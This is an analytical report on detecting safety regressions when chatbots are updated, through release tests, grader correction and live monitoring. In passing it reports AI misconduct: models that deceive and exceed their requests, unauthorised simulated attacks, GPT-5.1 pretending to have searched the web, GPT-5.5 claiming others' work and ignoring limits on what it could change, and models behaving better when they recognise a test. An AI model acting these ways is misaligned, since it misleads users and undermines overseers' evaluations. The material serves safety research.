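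The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by January 16, 2026. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that it shared their concerns and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real-world help. The statement did not address the demand for separation. Microsoft declined to comment, and no company's formal reply to the 16 demands appears to be public.

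The companies did not have to agree. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such joint letters have no legal force but create a record of a warning, which can help in a later lawsuit. In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, including Iowa, whose attorney general had signed the letter. The states accuse the company of a "reckless pursuit of profit", according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They have not yet proved their accusations in court. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

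OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. But an assessor who reports on a model has less power than one who can stop its release, and OpenAI's support for assessment doesn't commit it to giving up the final decision.

### Staged reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, since the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. Those recommendations are still subject to a minimum standard, because OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

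By November 2026, OpenAI reviewed its models for safety at several points. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the company's account in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. Before employee use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further safety tests and examines the alerts the model set off during employee use. Outside parties also test the most capable models. OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

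This approach treats training and release as separate decisions, each with its own dangers. A model in research might escape its test environment, while a released one might give dangerous advice to millions of people. Reviewing in stages also provides evidence that a single review before launch would lack, since weeks of use by employees can reveal faults that a fixed set of prompts misses. But employees aren't typical users, and few of them will ask the model to confirm a delusion.

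The reviews have stopped at least one major release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. The decision came a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI evidently put safety ahead of commercial gain in this case.

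Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that OpenAI shouldn't have made it. A company always has a financial reason to release its best model, and a rival may release a similar one while it waits. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough. This would deal with the conflict of interest better than any company committee could. But it would be hard to apply to ordinary chatbot updates, which can arrive monthly, unless the government set the safety floor and checked only some updates against it.

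Stopping the new model also did nothing about the one already on the market, GPT-6 Astra. Jackson mentions a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A body that can block new models also needs the power to withdraw those already released, which may be why both Georgetown and the attorneys general also asked for recall procedures.

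OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for a more demanding kind of review, on the day it confirmed the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines define a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI wants to require some structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

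A safety case requires the team to argue that the model is safe enough and explain why its tests would have found the faults that matter. With a floor, a candidate passes unless a test finds a fault, so a fault that nobody tests for gets through. For B, the team would have to account for the 20 extra unsafe answers and show that they weren't concentrated among people in crisis. The team could still make a bad argument sound convincing, so someone outside the team has to be able to reject it.

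Other laboratories have comparable rules for extreme dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists what the companies' published policies share, including conditions for halting development, timetables for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and some form of internal and external oversight. The details vary by company. The halting conditions cover capabilities that become dangerous before the company has safeguards ready. A four-point fall in ordinary refusals, such as C's, would not normally meet those conditions, so a company needs a separate rule for it.

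## Testing a candidate for lost safety behaviour before release

Candidate C, the popular model in the earlier example, had a refusal rate on harmful requests four percentage points lower than the incumbent's. A company can block the release of such a model only if its tests detect the loss, and it can't assume that a newer version is at least as safe as the one it replaces. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 tasks, in which an agent can reach its goal by breaking a rule. Five of the newer models broke rules less often than their predecessors, and four broke them more often. Two of the increases, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to be due to chance.

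A model can also improve on one kind of test and get worse on another. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT models resisted text-only attacks slightly better than older ones, while the success rate of attacks with images rose by 18%. Al Hasan and Biswas, by contrast, found that successive Llama models behaved similarly on one benchmark, with unsafe responses always below 0.12%. Prompts that every version handles safely would reveal a collapse in safety, but not the smaller losses that a routine update is more likely to cause.

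### The procedure

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, propose a release procedure for updated models of any kind. Adapted to a chatbot, it has seven steps:

1. Keep an exact copy of the incumbent, including its system prompt and settings.
2. Divide the test into slices. Each subject, such as fraud or self-harm, needs harmful, borderline and harmless prompts, and some of the tests should be long conversations.
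3. Choose the graders, and give each slice a margin, which is the largest loss the company will accept.
4. Finish the candidate using other prompts, then stop changing it.
5. Run both models on the same test prompts.
6. Compare the models prompt by prompt, and calculate the worst change on each slice that the data leave plausible.
7. Release the candidate only if that change is within the margin on every slice. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

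The team should run the incumbent again instead of reusing its old scores, because graders and prompts change between releases. The server can also affect the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three points across servers.

The test needs a separate score for each kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds, Kaplan found clear changes in two while the overall score stayed the same. Harmless prompts need separate scores too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests written in code, but only harmless requests written in code could show whether the model recognised the harm or refused anything in code.

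On a slice that represents 10,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of two percentage points allows up to 200 more unsafe answers a month. With a margin of zero, a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent would pass only about 5% of the time. For over-refusal, the margin limits how much the rate may rise.

The team also has to test every setting that users will get. Kaplan trained copies of a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested whether they would decline chances to expand their own resources or role. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model gave the safe answer 1.2 points less often than a copy trained only on good advice, a difference within the noise. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model gave it 30.4 points less often. A company that tested only the default setting would miss nearly all of that change, which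 would affect users who chose faster answers.

The system prompt can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives results with and without the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm without the prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time and its predecessor, Fable 5, did so 58% of the time. With the prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94% and Fable 5 scored 100%, which reversed their order, though both gaps are small relative to the margins of error.

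Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved well throughout, while OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that stayed within policy. These two rates can differ widely when conversations are long. If 98% of replies are acceptable and mistakes are independent, only 67% of 20-reply conversations contain no mistake. Conversations built from the same scenario also tend to have similar results. Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If differences between scenarios account for half the variation in results, those 160 conversations provide about as much information as 29 unrelated ones.

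### Comparing pair by pair

Suppose a slice has 200 harmful prompts. Both models refuse 189 of them and neither refuses 3. Five prompts are refused only by the incumbent and three only by the candidate, so the refusal rates are 97% and 96%. Only the eight disagreements matter for the comparison. If b is the number that only the incumbent refuses, c the number that only the candidate refuses, and n the number of prompts, then

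change = (c − b) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

lower bound = change − 1.645 × standard error.

The standard error measures how much the change would vary from one set of prompts to another. With a multiplier of 1.645, a candidate whose true loss equals the margin will wrongly pass about 5% of the time.

Here the change is −1.0 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. With a separate set of 200 prompts for each model, the standard error would be 1.8 points. Using the same prompts for both models therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 70% more prompts would. *Enmo Safety* (2026), a system that proposes and tests safety instructions for existing models, changed its release gate for a similar reason, to compare only items scored under both versions.

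Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest also tracking how often two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer and a refusal. In this example the models differ on 8 of 200 prompts, so this drift statistic is 4%. The team can then inspect the responses to those 8 prompts. The statistic counts improvements and losses alike, and it can't detect a change within a type, such as a refusal that no longer mentions a helpline.

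Some disagreement is due to chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan cites earlier work in which two OpenAI models from 2023 gave conflicting answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. A team can measure this variation by running the incumbent twice and comparing the two runs. If those runs differ on 4% of prompts, the candidate's 4% disagreement with the incumbent is no larger than the incumbent's own variation.

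### Why "no significant drop" is the wrong test

Many teams look for a statistically significant drop and release the candidate if they find none. That rule rewards weak evidence, since a small or noisy test will seldom find a significant drop even when safety has clearly declined. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate, which passes only if the lower bound is above the margin. The two rules can disagree in both directions, as these invented cases with a two-point margin show:

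| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 2,000 |
| Refused only by the incumbent | 5 | 50 |
| Refused only by the candidate | 3 | 30 |
| Change in refusal rate | −1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| Is the drop statistically significant? | No | Yes |
| Lower bound | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |
| "No significant drop" rule | Release | Keep the incumbent |
| Non-inferiority test | Keep the incumbent | Release |

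In the small test, the true loss could easily be three points, so the company doesn't know whether it is within the margin the company said it would accept. The large test gives equally good evidence that the loss is real and that it is within the margin. If the company dislikes that result, its margin was too wide, and it should choose a narrower one before the next release.

Published safety reports often use the language of the first rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable responses on extremism fell from 100% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 92.5% for the new model, and on self-harm from 98.7% to 95.9%. It states that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant" but does not give the number of prompts. If there were 40 extremism prompts, the drop would mean three new failures, which would not be significant, but the lower bound on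 the change would be roughly −14 points.

A model can score higher than its predecessor and still fail a non-inferiority test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's handling of self-harm as comparable to that of Mythos 5. In long conversations without a system prompt, the new model behaved appropriately 60% of the time and the old one 54%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. If those are 95% margins and the two results are independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the change is about −11 points. The model most likely improved or stayed the same, but the test is too small to rule out a serious loss.

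### How often each rule lets a harmful update through

Zhang and colleagues compare three decision rules. Each one releases the candidate if a particular number is no lower than minus the margin:

- The point-estimate rule uses the measured change itself.
- The no-detected-harm rule uses the change plus a multiple of the standard error, which is the most favourable value the data leave plausible.
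- The non-inferiority rule uses the change minus that multiple, which is the least favourable plausible value.

Suppose a candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The no-detected-harm rule releases it 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

A simulation ran 20,000 tests of a model that did slightly worse on one slice than its margin allowed and much better than before on every other slice. Each slice had 512 examples.

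| Rule | Harmful releases with 1 slice | With 8 slices | With 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule misses more harm as slices are added. Someone who runs 32 tests will find some significant results by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence from each test. This correction is normally good practice, but in tests for harm it lets more harm go unnoticed. A non-inferiority rule needs no such correction if every slice has to pass. An unsafe candidate has at least one slice beyond the margin, and its chance of wrongly passing on that slice is at most 5%, so its chance of passing on every slice is also at most 5%.

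The 99.7% sounds worse than it is, because the loss on the bad slice exceeded its margin by only a tenth. Any rule would detect a much larger loss more easily. The simulation is still a fair criticism of the no-detected-harm rule, because a company sets a margin to stop losses beyond it.

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is about 23%. In a simulation with 100 slightly harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that releasing any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the permitted 5% risk among the candidates, so that each had to pass at the 0.05% level, reduced this to 3.0%. A company can avoid the stricter standard by using development prompts to choose one candidate and running the release test only on that one.

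The same problem arises when a team repairs a failed candidate and tests it again on the same prompts. After enough attempts, a candidate will pass by luck or because the repairs fit those prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore require new data for each attempt, or a plan for repeated testing that the team set in advance.

*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) examines a similar choice in a simulation of incentives for ride-hailing drivers, where the aim was to increase trips without reducing service in neglected areas. Choosing by point estimate broke the limit on lost service in 16% of selections. The paper's method, which requires a cautious lower bound and allows for bias in the estimates, broke it in 0.06%. However, it kept the existing arrangement in about a quarter of runs, and a chatbot company that uses a similarly cautious test should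 expect to keep its existing model in some cases too.

### How much data the test needs

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small neural networks that read handwritten digits. In one version of the experiment, further training raised average accuracy, but every proposed update failed the release test, so the procedure returned the incumbent model in every run.

There were 35 to 37 test images of each digit, and the margin was three points. The lower bound was calculated without assuming how often the two models disagree, so with 36 images it lies about 41 points below the measured change. An update could have passed only by improving on every digit by about 38 points, which is impossible when the existing model is about 95% accurate. An update with no measured change would need more than 6,600 images of each digit to pass. These runs therefore show that the fallback works,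 but not that the procedure can approve a useful update. Nobody has yet shown that it can for a large language model at a reasonable cost.

The formula in the invented cases is less demanding because it uses the observed number of disagreements, but it is an approximation, and a rough one with only eight disagreements. If two models disagree on 4% of prompts, as in those cases, and the margin is two points, an equally safe candidate needs about 620 prompts in a slice to have an 80% chance of passing. A candidate that is truly one point worse needs about 2,500 for the same chance.

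Requiring every slice to pass further increases the number of prompts needed. With ten independent slices of 620 prompts, an equally safe candidate would pass all ten only 11% of the time. To restore the 80% chance, each slice would need about 1,340 prompts. A company with a limited budget therefore has to accept fewer slices, wider margins or a higher chance of failing an equally safe candidate. It should choose before testing, while nobody knows which option favours the candidate.

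Public tests are often far smaller. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only drops of 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' variability and little from the grader, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the grader. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions.

### Finding out whether ratings caused a drop

A failed slice shows that the candidate is less safe than the incumbent, but not why. The two models may differ in their example answers, reward models and much else. To measure the effect of user ratings, the company has to train candidates that differ only in the weight given to ratings, including one with a weight of zero. Meta's heart experiment used this design with three weightings.

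Kaplan's experiment shows why the zero-weight candidate is the right comparison. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, a copy trained only on good medical advice refused 78.6%, and one trained only on harmful advice refused 62.3%. Someone who compared only the original and the copy trained on harmful advice would blame that advice for the whole 25-point drop. About a third of the drop also occurred in the copy trained on good advice, although the test used so few requests that this part may be noise.

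A company could then plot refusal, over-refusal and satisfaction against the weight on ratings. These results are invented:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 97.0% | 3.0% | – |
| Candidate, ratings at 0 | 96.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 points |
| Candidate, ratings at 0.1 | 95.9% | 2.2% | +2.5 points |
| Candidate, ratings at 0.2 | 94.5% | 1.9% | +3.2 points |
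| Candidate, ratings at 0.3 | 91.0% | 1.8% | +3.5 points |

At a weight of 0.3, the candidate's refusal rate on harmful requests is six points lower than the incumbent's. Ratings account for five of those points, and something else in the update accounts for the sixth. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 seems worthwhile, since it increases satisfaction mainly by removing mistaken refusals. Raising it further makes the model comply with many more harmful requests and adds very little satisfaction.

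Any two of the three measures could mislead without the third. Refusal and satisfaction alone would suggest a simple conflict and hide how much of the early gain comes from better judgement about harmless requests. OpenAI publishes a chart for GPT-6 Astra that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. A company that trains on ratings also needs to measure satisfaction, to see which changes in behaviour accompany higher ratings.

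Each weight needs more than one training run, because runs with different random starting points can produce different models. The other changes in the update should stay in place in every run, in case ratings do damage only when combined with one of them, as OpenAI suspects happened in April 2025. Satisfaction is the hardest of the three to measure, since the company shouldn't give real users a model that has just failed its safety tests. Paid testers can instead compare how the failed candidates answer ordinary questions, though their tastes may differ from users'.

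### Errors in grading

All these calculations depend on the grader being right. A more accurate grader adds little precision, but a biased one can change the result. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports several defects in its own testing system, at least six of which made models look safer than they were. For example, a grader counted a response as a refusal when the model had only repeated the coded request. The paper points out that a broken safety test usually reports that no attack succeeded, and because that is good news, nobody looks for a bug.

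Graders can also mark acceptable responses as unsafe. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's apparent drop on hate speech, from 94.3% to 86.8%, to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that treating every non-refusal as harmful overstated the harm by a factor of two to three when each model faced attacks developed against it.

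Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for a grader's errors when testing whether a model's rate of unsafe answers is below a limit. People label a small sample, which gives an estimate of the share of unsafe answers the grader catches, t, and the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, f. A model exactly at the limit should then be flagged at the rate

f + (t − f) × limit.

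If the limit is 4%, t is 90% and f is 3%, that rate is 6.5%. The company also has to allow for uncertainty in t and f. Suppose people labelled 500 answers, 20 of them unsafe, and the grader judged 10,000 more. By the researchers' formula, the model passes only if the grader flags less than about 5.1% of those 10,000. Roughly four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of f, so more human labels would help, but having the grader judge another 10,000 answers would make little difference.

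Kaplan argues that a grader's biases largely cancel when the same grader judges both models. This is true of a constant bias, but errors also shrink the measured difference to t − f times its true size. With the same grader, a true loss of two points would appear as 1.74. The lower bound of −1.7 in the large invented test would become −2.0 after correction, so the candidate would only just pass. Errors also don't cancel if the candidate's responses are harder to grade. Fable 5.1, for example, sometimes declined to name an injection dose and then gave details about injecting more safely. People should therefore check a sample of responses from both models.

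### Leaked prompts and models that recognise tests

A candidate's training data may include the test prompts, or close copies of them, when the incumbent's did not. The candidate could then refuse those requests and still fail on new ones. To guard against this with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

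Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. The permanent set shows whether an old fault has returned, and the fresh set shows whether an improvement extends to unfamiliar prompts. If refusals rise by two points on the permanent set but fall by one on the fresh set, the team should suspect that the permanent prompts have leaked into training. Even without a leak, old attacks are a weak test of a new model. In the Gemma study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another.

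Models can also behave better because they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more often and got higher safety scores. In other experiments, changing models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests.

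It is uncertain how much a model's thoughts about being tested raise its refusal rate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) restarted models' reasoning with and without a sentence about being tested. When a sentence about a safety test was removed, models that returned to the idea refused 76.3% of the time and the others 67.2%, though much of that gap may reflect the kind of request. In the cleanest comparison, keeping the sentence raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points. If a candidate had such thoughts on half of the prompts and the incumbent on none, an effect of that size would add about two points to the candidate's refusal rate, enough to hide a loss as large as the whole margin.

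Kaplan could not rule out this problem but found no sign of it, since the questions that looked most like tests changed at least as much as the others. More realistic prompts are the obvious remedy. OpenAI replays recent conversations to estimate how common each kind of unsafe output would be. It expected about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies to be potential harassment violations before any outer filters.

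Replayed conversations are realistic, but 10,000 of them would contain only about six such replies, too few for a precise comparison. The estimates are also biased. When OpenAI replayed conversations with the same model that had originally taken part in them, the rates differed from those in the live product. A company therefore needs both difficult prompts, to measure small losses, and replayed conversations, to check whether the model behaves differently when nothing looks like a test.

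### Harms that no slice names

A candidate can pass every slice and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI measured how well its automatic monitor for coding agents would detect such faults. It removed one known type of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then gave the monitor examples of that type. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor still rated 95% of level-3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor would flag most new faults, but many would never reach a person. OpenAI said it was adding further stages to send unusual lower-rated cases to reviewers.

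Evaluators can also find such faults by reading the cases where the two models behave differently. OpenAI grouped the coding sessions that its monitor had flagged and found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what it could change, and act when the user had only asked a question. A total count of misbehaviour would have shown only that the new model was slightly worse.

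Experts can also find gains and losses that cancel out in an overall score. Anthropic's policy specialists read conversations about self-harm, where the overall scores of Mythos 5 and 5.1 were close. Mythos 5.1 was less likely to suggest clinically contested substitutes, such as holding ice cubes, and more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. But it sometimes implied that self-harm was an effective way to cope, even while discouraging it. Anthropic partly corrected this before launch by adding an instruction about it to its website's system prompt.

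For a release decision, experts should judge replies from the incumbent and the candidate without knowing which model wrote them, so that hopes for the new model don't influence them. They can start with the prompts on which the two models' replies differ, noting how serious each lost refusal is, and then hold long conversations of their own. If they find a new fault, the team can write prompts for it and add them as a slice before the release test begins.

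## Checking safety behaviour after release

Live users will do things that even a careful release test left out, such as coming back to one subject for weeks or using the chatbot for jobs its developers never considered. Some faults appear only in live use. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "calculator hacking". OpenAI was not testing for it when it released the model.

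OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where its safeguards can fall short. Signs of danger may be spread across many messages that each look harmless. OpenAI has since added safety summaries, which are meant to help its models recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. When OpenAI tested the summaries in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. A satisfaction metric would therefore not have shown whether this safeguard was working.

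### Why an A/B test misses rare harm

An A/B test puts both models in front of real users, but it needs a great many conversations to detect a rare fault. Suppose the incumbent gives a harmful response in 1 of every 10,000 conversations (p₁) and the candidate in 2 (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% two-sided level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

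or about 235,000 conversations. The test would then turn on about 24 harmful responses in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.2 per 10,000 would take about 4.3 million conversations per group.

A popular chatbot can easily supply 235,000 conversations per group, but the calculation assumes that someone labels each one correctly. At a minute each, labelling the 470,000 conversations in the two groups would take one reviewer about four years of full-time work.

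The MIT Media Lab warns that the averages companies normally watch may not show effects concentrated in a small group of users, so these averages can't replace safety checks after release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an idea of how rare the relevant conversations are:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
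| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes any suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These figures measure the users' condition, not the quality of ChatGPT's replies, most of which may have been good.

They also help to interpret the August 2026 update, after which the model scored worse on self-harm in offline tests but no decline appeared among live users. Offline, the share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. If live replies to suicidal users had worsened by as much, an A/B test would have needed about 220 such replies per group to detect it. At 0.05% of messages, that means about 440,000 messages per group. But the offline conversations were deliberately hard. If the live rates were a tenth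 as high, the test would have needed about 4.7 million messages per group. The problem may therefore have been confined to unusual conversations, or OpenAI's test, whose size is unknown, may have been too small to detect it.

### How classifier errors distort a rare rate

Companies use classifiers to label most live conversations because people can't read them all. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations with each model, it would produce these results:

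| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total flags | 1,090 | 1,180 |

Harm has doubled, but flags have risen by only 8% because more than nine in ten of the incumbent's flags are false. An A/B test that counted flags would need about 2.2 million conversations per group to detect the difference, over nine times as many as it would with perfect labels.

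The false-flag rate may also change. If the candidate's style raised it from 0.10% to 0.11%, the increase would add 100 flags, more than the real doubling of harm did.

OpenAI compares detecting rare cases to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its own prevalence estimates could contain the same error. If its system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. Georgetown Law criticises the company for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates. OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates and says they may change materially.

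Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A company that asks one clinician to label the current model's replies and another to label the new model's could mistake disagreement between the clinicians for a difference between the models.

### Looking where harm is likely

A company can make better use of its reviewers by sampling more heavily from conversations that a classifier flags as risky. Suppose the classifier flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and these contain 90 of the 100 harmful responses. Reviewers have time for 4,000 conversations. A random sample of that size would contain a harmful response less than half the time. If they read 3,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 others, they can expect to find about 27 harmful responses.

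The company then has to undo the distortion by weighting each group by its share of traffic. If the reviewers find 27 harmful responses among the suspicious conversations and none among the others, the estimated rate is

0.01 × (27 ÷ 3,000) + 0.99 × (0 ÷ 1,000) = 0.00009,

or 0.9 per 10,000, close to the true rate of 1.

This works well for the kinds of harm the classifier recognises. The harm rate in the other 99% of traffic remains uncertain, because finding no harm in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a rate as high as 30 per 10,000. A single harmful response in that sample would raise the overall estimate from 0.9 to 10.8 per 10,000. The company should therefore report the two groups separately. It should also keep reading some conversations that the classifier doesn't flag, where a new kind of fault is most likely to go unnoticed.

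Another way to save labels is to score safety slices within the A/B test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 opens with a request that the model should refuse, and the share of unsafe answers to these requests rises from 10% to 20%. If all the harm occurs in these conversations, the overall rate rises from 1 to 2 per 10,000, as before. A reviewer needs to label only about 200 conversations per group instead of 235,000. The company still needs nearly 200,000 conversations per group to find those 200, so using a slice barely reduces the traffic the test needs.

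The slice of conversations has to depend on what the user asked before the model replied. If it included every conversation that turned dangerous, a model that led more people into danger would change which conversations were in the slice, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Each user should count once, since someone who is refused may rephrase the request ten times.

The lack of a significant difference in a slice is weak evidence that there is no difference, because the slice may have too little data to detect one. A release test should be a non-inferiority test for the same reason. The company also needs to follow some people for longer than a typical A/B test lasts, because a delusion can take weeks to develop.

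### Reading ratings beside safety labels

Labels also change the meaning of user ratings. In this invented example, each model has 1,000 rated conversations in which it should have refused:

| Model | Refused | Complied | Thumbs-up for refusals | Thumbs-up for compliance | Thumbs-up overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 950 | 50 | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| More compliant candidate | 850 | 150 | 20% | 80% | 29% |
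| More tactful candidate | 950 | 50 | 26% | 80% | 29% |

Both candidates raise approval by about six points in conversations that call for refusal. The first does so by giving three times as many unsafe answers, while the second refuses just as often but explains its refusals better. The company should therefore treat a rise in thumbs-up in these conversations as a warning until labels show that the model is still refusing. If these conversations make up one in 1,000 ratings, the rise adds only 0.006 points to the product's overall approval, so nobody would notice it unless the company measured them separately.

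The same interpretation applies to other safety behaviours. Users gave above-average approval to the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues considered potentially disempowering, but severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A company could track both how common such conversations are and how often users approve of them. If both rise after an update, users are having harmful conversations more often and liking them more.

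### Replaying recent conversations

A company can also test a candidate model on real requests without showing users its answers. OpenAI does this by having the candidate rewrite the last reply in recent conversations. It uses an automatic grader to measure how often each kind of misbehaviour appears in the new replies, and treats those rates as a forecast for the live product. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on live conversations.

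Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time.

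This is one possible explanation for the conflicting results on self-harm in August 2026, since a loss on difficult prompts may not appear in ordinary traffic. The loss still matters, because a person in an unusually difficult conversation may be the one most in danger.

Replay is less reliable for estimating the size of a change. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers can reduce. Across all 20 categories, replay was on average no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. Replay did better where rates had changed substantially.

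The method covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how the conversation would continue. OpenAI also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let the company use their data to improve models. The method can also miss very rare failures. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is the reweighting method again. That can't help with dangers that arise only from a new feature, because no earlier conversation used it.

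### Deciding in advance when to restore the old model

Monitoring protects users only if a bad result leads to action. A company should decide before release which results will make it restore the old model. Otherwise people will argue about the threshold when they already know users like the new version.

Suppose the old model gives unsafe answers to 10% of the requests in some subset, and reviewers label 200 of the new model's conversations from that subset each day. If the new model is equally safe, they should find about 20 unsafe answers a day. If the company restores the old model whenever reviewers find 33 or more in a day, an equally safe model would trigger this rule about once a year. A model with an unsafe rate of 20% would trigger it on the first day about 91% of the time. A model with a rate of 15% would trigger it on only about three days in ten, so the company also needs a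 rule for weekly totals.

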